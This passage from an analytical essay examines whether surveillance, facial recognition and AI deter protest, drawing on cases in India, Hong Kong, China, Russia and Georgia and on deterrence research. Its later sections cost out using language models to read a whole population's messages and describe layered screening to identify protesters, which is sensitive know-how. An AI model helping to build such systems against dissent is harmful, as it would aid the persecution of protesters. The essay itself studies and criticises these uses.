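Delhi Police said they were looking only for wanted people and those with criminal records, and did not claim to see everything. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that they later repeated this to the Supreme Court and said they had identified 2,873 such people in a week. Protesters had little reason to rely on this assurance. Kava and Karunakaran point out that India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, and Tharien said he had seen police detain students they recognised from footage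 by their bags or mask styles. Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* reports that the authorities also increased social media monitoring and removed abusive posts about the prime minister.

In September the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the system had flagged 25 people who were in jail at the time. There were probably many more errors, because most people who are wrongly matched can't be ruled out so easily. If 5 per cent of the people in the database were in jail and false matches fell on them at random, 25 matches to prisoners would imply about 500 false matches in total. This is the kind of public failure that Anastasopoulos and Lian have in mind. But the news came after weeks of protest, so it can't explain why students had turned out, and it wouldn't reassure a student whom the camera recognised correctly.

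### Punishment after the crowd has gone home

In Hong Kong, Moscow and mainland China, much of the authorities' response came after the demonstrations. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* found that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas have used information from protest surveillance as evidence in criminal trials.

Hong Kong's 2019 protests began over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. On 16 June, organisers counted nearly two million marchers, while the police estimated 338,000 at the peak. Protesters used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. In August, some sawed down new "smart" lampposts because they thought the lampposts could recognise faces, which the government denied. The government withdrew the bill in September and banned masks in October, but large protests continued until the pandemic reached the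 city in early 2020.

On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Thousands of people protested the next day, and the police arrested about 370. After that, mass demonstrations stopped. The coalition behind the annual 1 July march, which Cantoni and colleagues had studied in 2016, disbanded in 2021.

Hong Kong police arrested more than 10,000 people over the 2019 protests but had charged fewer than a third of them by 2023, so thousands spent years not knowing whether they would be prosecuted. In 2024 a court sentenced 45 opposition figures to between four and ten years in prison for their part in an unofficial 2020 primary election.

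Throughout 2019, Hong Kong's protesters expected cameras to film them, so the main change in 2020 was the punishment they were likely to face. Pandemic rules against gatherings also helped keep people off the streets, and many of the government's opponents emigrated. These changes better explain the movement's end than facial recognition does.

The White Paper protests of November 2022, which spread across China after the fire in Urumqi, were much smaller. Crowds, mostly in the hundreds, gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities and held up blank sheets of paper to protest without writing anything forbidden. Six weeks earlier, one man had hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing, and the police had taken him away at once. Some of the November crowds repeated his slogans.

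On 7 December the government abandoned most of its COVID-19 restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the protests contributed, along with the strain on the economy and the administration. Meanwhile, police were tracking down participants, some of whom believed they had been identified through their phones. Cao Zhixin, an editor who had attended a vigil in Beijing, recorded a video in case she disappeared. The police detained her in December and held her until April 2023.

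No protest on the same national scale followed in the next two years, but in February 2023 thousands of pensioners demonstrated in Wuhan over cuts to their medical benefits. Like the Iranian pensioners, they had a limited demand and probably expected the authorities to treat them less harshly than opponents of the government.

Moscow's police have used metro cameras to punish protesters and to stop them on their way to protests. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him and detained him in the metro a few days later, and a court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights, but by then Russia had left the court's system.

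In April 2021, thousands of people marched in Moscow in support of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader. Police made few arrests that day but visited people whom cameras had recorded over the following weeks. Anti-war protests broke out across Russia when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and police detained about 15,000 people within weeks. CIVICUS Lens reports that Russia has since extended facial recognition from five regions to 62, and that police stop people with a record of protesting when they might be heading to another demonstration.

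Street protest in Moscow has since been rare and mostly small. Harsh new laws against criticising the army must explain much of this, and many opponents of the war have left the country. Yet in March 2024 thousands queued for Navalny's funeral in front of cameras, and some chanted against the war. Police later detained some mourners. Attending a funeral is legal, which may have made it seem safer than marching.

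Delayed punishment could weaken a movement because it reaches people one at a time. Police can arrest someone at home, with no crowd to protect them and no journalist to film it. Suppose police punish 5 per cent of the participants after each march, and each punishment persuades three other participants to give up. The movement then loses a fifth of its members each time, and after five marches a crowd of 10,000 has shrunk to about 3,300. But if each punishment also angers four new people into joining, the crowd stays the same size. The evidence from East Germany and Poland suggests that such anger can matter, at least where people know what the police have done.

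Delay also gives a movement time to grow, because others may decide that it is safe to join while the first marchers are still getting home safely. In Georgia, protests in 2023 made the government withdraw a bill against organisations with foreign funding, and the police expanded their filming of protesters only later, according to *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026). But the government brought the bill back in 2024, and parliament passed it despite more protests.

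### Masks, missing leaders and brief gatherings

Çetinkaya and Lubrani studied protest in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia and found that people had adapted to surveillance more than they had given up. Protesters cover their faces, take turns at organising, and spread their activity over many places and short periods. Çetinkaya and Lubrani call this "self-shielded contestation".

Hong Kong's protesters worked in a similar way in 2019. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* summarises research on anonymous polls in large chat groups, where participants chose tactics together. Anonymity protected them, the polls gave thousands of people the sense that they had made the decision, and the police had few obvious leaders to arrest.

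These precautions don't always work. Tharien's account suggests that police in Delhi could recognise people by the style of their masks, and CIVICUS Lens mentions a Chinese company that claims to identify masked faces with 95 per cent accuracy. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* notes that the Ugandan activists, who protest in small groups, are much more visible to the police than members of a large crowd.

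The precautions also do political harm, which Çetinkaya and Lubrani think may prove the more serious problem. The harm depends on what a movement hides. Ten thousand masked people in one square hide their names but still show how many they are. If the same people hold a hundred gatherings of a hundred each, someone who would join only a crowd of at least 5,000 never sees one. A movement that scatters to protect its members may therefore lose the people who were waiting for it to grow.

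Protesters can make up for some of this by posting videos online as long as the network stays up, but a government can shut it down quickly, as Iran's did in January. A movement without leaders also has nobody who can negotiate or promise to end the protests in return for a concession.

It is less clear that these drawbacks explain why protests fail. Çetinkaya and Lubrani write that Serbia's protests have rarely produced lasting institutional change, but the prime minister resigned during them in January 2025. Çetinkaya and Lubrani also don't compare self-shielded movements with open ones facing the same governments. Hong Kong's crowds were among the most visible in recent history, and they still didn't win most of their demands.

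Surveillance also changes who takes part. In Turkey, students and young activists have kept protesting since Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, was imprisoned in 2025. Journalists, academics and public employees increasingly stay away or censor themselves, because they have more to lose if they are prosecuted months later. A government may find a crowd of students easier to ignore than one that includes its own employees.

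### The protests that never formed

The people in these crowds had already overcome whatever fear they felt. Protests that people were too frightened to start usually leave no record, so studying famous protests will make surveillance look weaker than it is.

Suppose a country would have had 100 protests without surveillance, and fear of being identified prevents 80 of them. The other 20 go ahead because people care more about those grievances or expect milder punishment. A researcher who studies those 20 will find crowds defying the cameras every time, even though surveillance prevented the other 80.

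The same is true within a single crowd, where observers can count the people who marched but not those who stayed away. Nobody knows how many teachers and civil servants stayed at home in Budapest, or whether the Delhi protests would have been twice as large without the tower. When someone in the Moscow metro looks up at the camera by the ticket barrier and decides to go home, there is no trace of it, as there is when police stop a known protester.

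## Is it the belief or the capability that reduces protest?

A crowd may be smaller because people were afraid to come or because the police stopped them on the way. To tell which matters more, researchers need cases in which people's beliefs about surveillance differ from what the authorities can do.

### One classmate in five

In a note to *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, Richard Popplewell writes that when he was at the University of Olomouc in Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1989, Czechs there generally believed that one in five of their fellow students worked for the secret police. He thought it unimportant whether they were right, because the fear limited free discussion just as much as if one in five really had been an informer.

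A student who believes that one in five classmates is an informer will put the chance that a group of four includes at least one at 59 per cent. If the true share were one in 50, the chance would be only 8 per cent, but the student would be just as careful.

This is one visitor's impression, and it concerns conversation rather than protest. Students in Prague presumably had much the same fears, yet that November they held the march that began the end of communist rule in Czechoslovakia. The belief that spoiled a discussion in a student bar may not be enough to keep people off the streets once they think the government is weakening.

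### How people judge the risk of punishment

Criminologists have far more data on perceived risk, but their data is about crime, not protest. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews decades of studies and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, also calls perceived certainty the most important factor.

Nagin's conclusion seems to conflict with the evidence from Xinjiang and Iran, where severity mattered a great deal, but it rests largely on studies of sentences that were already long, where a few more years made little difference. Nagin also describes an experiment in which the imminent threat of even a short time in prison was a powerful incentive for people to pay their court fines. A fine of 500 euros and years in a camp differ much more than the punishments compared in most of these studies, so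 severity could easily matter more for protest.

Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible, because people who see an officer don't commit the crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crime rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is nearby, changed less. But visible officers can also arrest people, so the Danes had been right to believe they risked arrest while the police were there.

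A change in belief had less effect in a study by Hjalmarsson, which Nagin also describes. When young American men reached the age at which adult courts would try them, their estimates of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they then committed fewer crimes. The change may have been too small to matter.

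If perceived risk deters people, it matters whether perceived risk follows actual risk. In *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States about how certain, severe and swift punishment was for four serious crimes, then compared the answers with official records. Only two of their 20 estimates showed that people in counties with more punishment also perceived more of it. One showed the opposite, and the other 17 were not significant.

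Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, concludes that the close connection many researchers assume between actual and perceived risk almost certainly doesn't exist. Others don't accept that this undermines deterrence theory and, according to *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research*, consider the mismatch misleading and uninformative. One reason to agree is that most of the people Kleck and colleagues interviewed had probably never thought of robbing anyone and had no reason to learn how often local robbers went to prison. Someone planning a demonstration has much more reason to find out what happened to previous organisers.

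The mismatch suggests that ordinary people can misjudge enforcement for years, which makes a lasting bluff about surveillance more plausible. But their mistakes needn't favour the government. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, reports that many Chinese citizens don't feel that surveillance puts them personally at risk, even though their cities are full of cameras with signs announcing them. A ruler who relies on belief alone therefore can't be sure that people will believe they are at risk.

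### Warning signs and bicycle thieves

Researchers tested a bluff by putting up signs at three places on a university campus where thieves often took bicycles, to make the thieves feel watched. Over the following year, thefts there fell by 62 per cent, but thefts on the rest of the campus rose by 65 per cent. If both areas had started with the same number of thefts, the total would have barely changed. The thieves apparently took the signs seriously and stole elsewhere.

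Armitage, Smyth and Pease studied real street cameras in Burnley, in north-west England. Crime fell in the areas that had them and didn't move to neighbouring areas. The proportional effect didn't vary by time of day, although the cameras presumably saw less at some hours. Offenders may therefore have been reacting more to the presence of the cameras than to what the cameras could record. The effect weakened somewhat over time, as Bentham would have expected once people had tested whether anyone was watching.

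Applying these results to protest is risky. A thief wants to go unseen and can usually find another bicycle, while protesters want an audience and often choose a main square or a government building because people will notice them. They may decide that being noticed is worth being filmed.

Evidence from China suggests that this difference matters. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, found that between 2014 and 2019 crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. The two most detailed studies of Chinese surveillance and protest both found a comparable city-wide effect from facial recognition, but not from cameras alone.

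### Facial recognition and the weather

Police tend to buy facial recognition where there has been unrest, so a simple comparison between cities could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott something. They also searched nearly three million government procurement contracts and identified 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

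"AI-tocracy" first confirms that unrest led police to buy more surveillance technology. When a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, had more unrest than usual, its police bought more facial recognition in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to estimate the effect in the other direction, because it affects unrest but the police can't influence it. They took 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, but it did better on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because people in many places were then ready to protest and local conditions helped determine where they did.

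If two cities have weather equally favourable to unrest on such a day, and unrest rises less in the one whose police already have more facial recognition, the technology may be the reason. The table shows how much unrest rises when the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to it. The last column shows the rise when the authorities had also bought one standard deviation more of the technology by the previous quarter.

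| Technology | Rise in unrest with average purchases | Rise in unrest with higher purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial-recognition firms' products bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

More police facial recognition cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter, and combining it with cameras cut the effect by more than half. The margin of error for facial recognition alone runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Cameras without facial recognition did not suppress unrest.

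The last row of the table tests whether well-run or technologically advanced cities have less unrest anyway. If they did, purchases by hospitals and schools should be associated with a similar reduction, but the small change in that row is not statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues also found that past unrest didn't change how much the weather mattered, and that accounting for police recruitment made almost no difference.

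These results don't show that unrest fell overall. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more facial recognition is associated with a drop in unrest of less than 0.01 standard deviations. More facial recognition combined with cameras is associated with a rise of about 0.25, perhaps because police buy both where trouble persists. Facial recognition may have made outbreaks smaller when conditions favoured them and changed little the rest of the time. The incidents were concentrated in relatively few places and quarters, which may have a large influence on the result. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

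They also leave open how the technology might reduce unrest. They say police might use it to identify new faces in a protest, follow suspicious people in their daily lives, or deter people thinking of joining. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that it seems "effective in chilling unrest". A chilling effect usually means people hold back out of fear, but the study measured unrest and purchases, not fear.

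### Two hundred metres

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, tries to separate deterrence from pre-emption. Its researchers used image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures from 577,637 locations in China. They compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests, and used procurement records to measure each city's capacity for facial recognition. They expected cameras to deter protests and facial recognition to pre-empt them.

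The number of cameras in a city had no reliable relationship with the number of protests there. Protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, but there were tentative signs that some had moved to places 200 to 400 metres away. Beyond that, the cameras made no difference. Cities with more capacity for facial recognition had clearly fewer protests, and the association was strongest where cameras were densest. This fits the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras and facial recognition suppress more unrest together, since the software needs images to analyse.

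Like the bicycle thieves, the protesters moved a short distance when they felt watched. But moving a few streets can matter more to a protest than to a theft. If demonstrators gather behind a government building instead of in front of it, fewer officials, passers-by and potential recruits see them, even though the city's protest total stays the same.

The protests in the camera study probably took place between 2010 and mid-2017. *Selection and Description Bias in Protest Reporting by Government and News Media* (Zhang, Lu and Bai) describes a dataset called CASM-China that covers just over 136,330 protests from those years. The camera study reports a matching number of protests, which suggests that it uses the same data. If so, it covers the early years of facial recognition in China, and today's systems may have a larger effect.

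### Fewer protests or fewer reports

Zhang and Pan (2019), in *CASM*, built that dataset by training software to recognise social media posts about protests from their text and pictures. The dataset therefore omits any protest that nobody posted about. This is a serious problem for a study of surveillance, because people who feel watched may post less. In Kazakhstan, a reminder of online surveillance made people less willing to answer a question about protest.

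Suppose that a city has 100 protests a year and witnesses post pictures of 50 of them. The police then buy facial recognition, and witnesses become afraid that officers will trace the pictures to them. If they now post pictures of only 40 protests, the dataset shows a fall of 20 per cent although nobody has stopped protesting.

Beraja and colleagues drew on news reports, which have their own gaps because the Chinese state controls the media. They argue that censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. The two studies used very different records of unrest, yet both found an effect for facial recognition and none for cameras alone, which is also reassuring. But fear among witnesses could affect both sets of records, since journalists depend on witnesses too.

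Both studies measure facial recognition by what officials bought. ChinaFile, which has examined Chinese procurement notices, warns that purchases don't reliably predict what officials install or how well they use it. If many systems went unused, the working ones probably had a larger effect than the studies suggest. But cities that buy a lot of facial recognition may also have richer or more determined police forces, which could reduce protest in other ways.

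### What a purchase does to people's beliefs

Facial recognition is a measure of capability, but a city's residents may also become more afraid when the city acquires it. Chinese media often report on cameras helping police catch a suspect within hours. Someone who reads such a story may decide not to march even if the software would never have recognised them. Part of the fall in protest that the 2026 study attributes to pre-emption could therefore be due to deterrence.

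The number of cameras is a poor measure of how much people fear surveillance. Chinese cities have so many that another dozen may not make anyone feel more watched. Officials also present cameras as a form of care. When Guo showed Chinese respondents a government message about how digital surveillance helps to look after children and the elderly, support for expanding it rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. People who associate cameras with this kind of help may not fear them much, however the police use them.

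Comparisons between cities also can't detect the effect of a fear that is equally common in all of them. Suppose every city would have 100 protests a year without surveillance, and fear of identification prevents 50 of them everywhere. In cities with facial recognition, the police also find and stop the organisers of another ten. A researcher would count 50 protests in some cities and 40 in others, and correctly conclude that facial recognition had cut protest by a fifth. But the researcher would miss the much larger effect of fear, because there would be no city without it for comparison.

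Data on detentions could help distinguish the two explanations. If facial recognition reduces protest by pre-emption, police who acquire it should start detaining more organisers shortly before planned protests. If it works by deterrence, fewer people should try to organise protests, so the police should have fewer people to detain. A city that bought the system in secret would provide an even better test, because people could not be deterred by a system they didn't know about.

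### The officials who knock on doors

Recognising an organiser achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Guo studied the people who often do this in China, neighbourhood workers recruited by local governments to watch residents. In many neighbourhoods, they start each month with ten points, and their pay depends partly on how many they keep. They lose one point for failing to visit someone on a watch list or to keep proper records, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

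Guo found that both these workers and cameras were associated with fewer protests. The camera result conflicts with the other two studies, which found no reliable overall effect. Only the workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest. They know the residents, and they can promise one person that officials will look into a grievance while warning another about the consequences of pursuing it. They may therefore prevent some protests by getting people what they wanted, which is neither deterrence nor pre-emption.

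Minxin Pei made a related point to Kuo, arguing that China's surveillance is formidable because the Communist Party combines the technology with an organisation that reaches throughout society. Other authoritarian governments that buy Chinese equipment will get better at watching people, but they won't get the same results from the hardware alone. Chinese institutions are also trying to respond faster once they notice an incident. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that combines cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn the police as soon as an incident starts to develop.

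### How fear makes the police's job easier

Believing they are under surveillance reliably changes what people are willing to say, and it seems to change where they protest. The larger falls in protest have so far occurred where authorities could identify people and intervene. I think this makes the strong claim's fourth premise, that the effect lasts even where capability falls short of belief, one of its weaker premises. Anastasopoulos and Lian's panopticon bluff may well produce extra obedience, but nobody has shown that a bluff alone can keep a whole country from protesting. The evidence can't rule this out either, because a fear shared by everyone wouldn't show up in comparisons between cities.

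The two mechanisms may also reduce protest more together than either would alone. Suppose that the police in a city can follow 50 people closely, and that 500 residents would be willing to organise a protest if they felt safe. Without fear, the police could stop only 50 of them. If fear persuades 460 to keep quiet, the other 40 would still be willing to organise, but the police could follow all of them.

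## What does AI change about surveillance and punishment?

The police in the last example could follow only 50 people closely. Every secret police force has had some limit like this, usually because its officers had only so much time. Twentieth-century devices could record a conversation, but officers still had to listen to the tape and interpret it, as Weber notes in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation. AI loosens this limit, though by different amounts for reading what people write, identifying them and punishing them.

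### Reading everyone's messages

Suppose 16.4 million people, about the population of East Germany, each send 50 messages a day. Language models process text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. If the average message is 30 tokens long, these people produce 24.6 billion tokens a day, or about 18 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 154,000 people, more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff of about 91,000.

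Software can do the same reading. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. At that price, reading a day's messages costs $2,460. GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, costs 20 times as much.

A government may not want to depend on an American company, which could cut it off as Microsoft partly did with Unit 8200. It can instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. One is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose licence allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Another is a small model from the chipmaker Nvidia, for which *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the prices of five hosting companies. The table uses hosting prices as a rough estimate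 of what running the models would cost.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading a day's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, cheapest host | $0.02 | $492 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $3,690 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $49,200 |

Adding 500 tokens of instructions and a 20-token verdict for each person raises the cost of using Luna to about $3,440 a day, or $1.3 million a year. The government could then have Sol reread the most suspicious 1 per cent of messages for another $490 a day. It could also delay the work until off-peak hours, when DeepSeek (2026) charges half its peak rate.

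Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price at which AI could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. If that continues, a model as good as Sol would read the country's messages for about $3,800 a day by late 2027. The decline slows as an ability gets older, to about 4.7-fold a year after two years, and Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year and another of only about threefold a year on one mathematics test. The disagreement hardly matters for reading private messages, because even a poor country could pay today's price.

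Getting the messages is the harder part. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so intercepting it on the way doesn't reveal what it says. But encryption doesn't help once the police have opened one of the phones. In Zambia, according to Weber, engineers from the Chinese company Huawei helped local officials get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had failed on their own. In China the state has less need to break in, since a 2017 law obliges every company to cooperate with the intelligence services. Weber also predicts that quantum computers will make today's encryption obsolete. If two people leave their phones at home and talk on a walk, though, there is no text to read.

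### Putting names to people

The state can usually trace a message to an account or phone number. A masked marcher is harder to identify, and combining records helps the police most. Suppose cameras film the same marcher at a demonstration, at a bus stop and outside a shop, and 10,000 phones were near the demonstration. If one in 100 of those phones was also at the bus stop when the marcher was, about 100 remain. If one in 100 of the remaining phones was then outside the shop with the marcher, about one is left. If the marcher bought something by card, the shop's records could supply a name without the phone. More phones would match if the marcher travelled home with neighbours, but a detective can check five or ten by hand.

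Police could have done much of this 20 years ago for one murder suspect. Software makes it practical for a whole crowd, because it can find the same face or coat in thousands of hours of video. It also makes each precaution less useful. Someone with a 70 per cent chance of evading each of three systems has only a 34 per cent chance of evading all three, if the chances are independent. In Xinjiang, taking precautions could itself arouse suspicion.

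*We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* (Karpa, 2026) describes recent systems of this kind at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people. Its agents scan faces in the street with a phone app. Another app, from the data company Palantir, uses the health-insurance records of 79 million people to help ICE decide where to carry out raids. ICE has also bought phone locations that advertisers collect when an app shows an advertisement. An official can draw a circle around the site of a protest on a map and see where the phones inside it went afterwards. By buying the data, ICE avoids needing the warrant that a phone company would require.

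Karpa writes that ICE is using location data to track protesters, but the post relies on other people's reporting and doesn't show that the tracking has kept anyone away from a protest. The American company Flock started with cameras that read number plates, but Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026) argue in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that its system can now track dissenters.

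The public may not object much to AI surveillance until it is hard to remove. In late 2022 Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about an imaginary government platform that combined facial recognition, video and official databases. About 41 per cent of those who read that it could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest still approved. Approval was 33 per cent among people under 30 and 51 per cent among those over 60. Karpa and Rochlitz describe a "ratchet effect", in which such systems are hard to dismantle once they exist, so a later government with worse intentions inherits them. The ability to identify people can therefore outlast any one ruler's policy, which is relevant to claims about permanent control.

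### Punishing a whole crowd

Crowds have protected people mainly because the police could punish only a few of them. If the police arrest 500 people in a march of 70,000, each person's risk of arrest is 0.7 per cent. But if software identified 80 per cent of the crowd and froze their bank accounts for a month, each person's risk of punishment would be 80 per cent whether 1,000 people came or half a million. People who join only when a crowd is large enough to be safe would then never join.

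The penalty can also be much milder than prison and still deter people. Suppose that, in the model by Daymude and colleagues, an arrest has a severity of 50 and a frozen account has a severity of 1.5. A 0.7 per cent chance of arrest then carries an expected penalty of about 0.36, while an 80 per cent chance of a frozen account carries one of 1.2. Someone who gains 1 by marching would risk the arrest but stay at home to avoid the frozen account. Automation also makes the threat more believable, because the authority has less reason to hold back if it can punish people without an officer, court or cell.

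Automatic punishment of an entire crowd is still a projection. The closest precedent is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or even leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people who turned red often got no clear explanation or workable appeal. When officials in Henan reportedly used red codes against bank depositors in 2022, the officials chose the targets and the code enforced the restrictions. Weber writes that officials still make most security decisions, although algorithms can increasingly suggest repressive measures or even carry them out. Weber also thinks that China's central bank digital currency could let the state watch and control what people buy. A government could then block the purchase of a train ticket to the capital without freezing a person's other spending.

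Automation removes the work of punishing people but not the political consequences. Freezing 56,000 marchers' accounts in one city would also hurt their children, landlords and employers, who would all know whom to blame. In East Germany, counties with more political prisoners began protesting slightly earlier, even though those prisoners were far fewer than the marchers in this example. Hungary's government would have faced an election after fining 100,000 Pride marchers even if the fines had cost nothing to send.

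A government could reduce the anger by making the penalty short and reversible. Someone whose account is restored on Monday, but will be suspended again if they march on Saturday, has a reason not to march. Long detention, by contrast, can leave people feeling that they have nothing more to lose, as it did with Ehmet in Xinjiang.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI will disappoint rulers who want to find opponents before they act. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off above which it flags a person. If the cut-off is low, the system flags many harmless people, which makes them resentful and wastes police time, and if it is high, the system misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

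Their calculation starts from the fact that active dissidents are rare. Suppose ten people in a population of one million are threats, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. It would flag all or nearly all of the ten threats, along with about 10,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a threat. If an officer needed an hour to investigate each one, a single scan would occupy 1,250 officers for a working day.

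AI could make this worse by making it cheap enough for a government to scan everyone daily, because each scan would produce another set of errors. If the errors fell on people at random each time, about 97 per cent of harmless people would come under suspicion at least once in a year. In practice, the scans would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist who writes about bombs or a man who shares an activist's name.

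Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers swing between too much control and too little, and their main example is China's sudden exit from its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022. This example only weakly supports a claim about political prediction. The health codes were meant to detect infection, which was not rare by then, and the government had a strong economic reason to change course regardless of the codes' error rate.

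### Can better AI escape the dilemma?

Better AI can reduce the number of false alarms by lowering the error rate, even though it can't make dissidents more common. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events."

Suppose that everyone the first system flags goes through a second check, also 99 per cent accurate, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It clears 99 per cent of the 10,000 harmless people, leaving about 100, and keeps nearly all of the threats. The police then have a list of about 110 people, one in 11 of whom is a real threat. Fourteen officers could work through the list in a day. A false alarm also matters less if it leads to another machine reading messages instead of a police visit. Having Sol reread a day's messages from all 10,000 people would cost about $30.

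The calculation depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If a fifth of the harmless people were flagged because of something that causes errors in both checks, such as a sarcastic remark or a cousin in the opposition, those 2,000 people stay on the list, along with about 80 of the rest. The second check then cuts false alarms about fivefold instead of a hundredfold. Two models trained on the same police files would probably share many such errors. A government would do better to compare different kinds of evidence, such as what someone writes and where they go, which gives it one more reason to join its databases.

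More computing power doesn't correct false records. Local officials in a dictatorship have reason to hide unrest when their superiors want calm and to invent threats when their superiors want vigilance. The companies that sell the software also exaggerate its reliability. If an official has falsely recorded someone as an extremist, every later check that uses the record will repeat the mistake. Automated reading might help with part of this, because leaders in the capital could have a model summarise people's own messages instead of relying on reports softened at each level of officials, as happened in the Stasi. But people who suspect that the government is reading their messages may still hide what they think.

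The people the government most wants to find try hardest to avoid detection. They use coded language, change apps or leave their phones at home. If organisers learn to evade each check half the time, the first check catches five of the ten, and only two or three of those are still on the list after the second. The 100 harmless people, who took no precautions, are all still on it. Newer models can probably work out new slang from context better than a list of banned words could, so evasion may become harder for people who keep writing to one another, though not for those who stop.

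Some governments also care less about false accusations than the argument assumes, as the mass detentions in Xinjiang showed. Such a government can set the cut-off low and detain all 10,010 people on the first list, though it still has to pay for the cells and makes enemies of 10,000 families.

The dilemma applies mostly to prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming who someone is once the state has a suspect, and everyone in a crowd in a square is already a suspect. If 100,000 of a million residents march and a system is 99 per cent accurate at telling who took part, it correctly names 99,000 marchers and wrongly names 9,000 people who stayed at home. About 92 per cent of the people it names did march. False alarms are therefore a serious obstacle to finding a handful of organisers in advance, but a much smaller one to punishing a crowd afterwards. AI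 may add more to deterrence than to pre-emption, even though the clearest evidence so far is for systems that identify people.

### When the bluff comes true

Bentham expected an exaggerated fear of surveillance to fade as people tested it, but AI could prevent that. In the model of Daymude and colleagues, ν measures how closely the authority watches. Suppose automated reading and identification raise ν from 0.2 to 0.9. The authority then misses 3 per cent of fairly bold acts (level 0.7), down from 24 per cent, and 8.5 per cent of mild ones (level 0.15), down from 68 per cent. Few people would have an escape to tell their friends about, and the belief that surveillance is inescapable would last because it was nearly correct.

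This matters more to the strong claim than any improvement in the bluff. If a government's capability matches the fear, the claim no longer needs its weak fourth premise, that fear lasts even where capability falls short of it. A government could plausibly have that capability for messages on services it can read and for crowds in places full of cameras. It is much less plausible that a government could know what people intend to do, or hear what they say to each other in a field.

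AI could also make surveillance more capable than people believe it is. Software that secretly reads messages would help the police find organisers but would frighten nobody. A government that also wanted to frighten people could send an automatic warning to everyone the software flagged. But at an error rate of 1 per cent, each scan would send warnings to 10,000 of every million harmless people. They would learn that the system makes mistakes, but not that it misses some people who march.

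The warnings would also lead people to fake loyalty in their messages, as Kuran's argument implies, so the government would learn less from the software about what they think. Phones and cameras would still show who had met whom, but the government might have to go back to recruiting informers to find out what they had said.

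## What checks on power would remain if mass protest were deterred?

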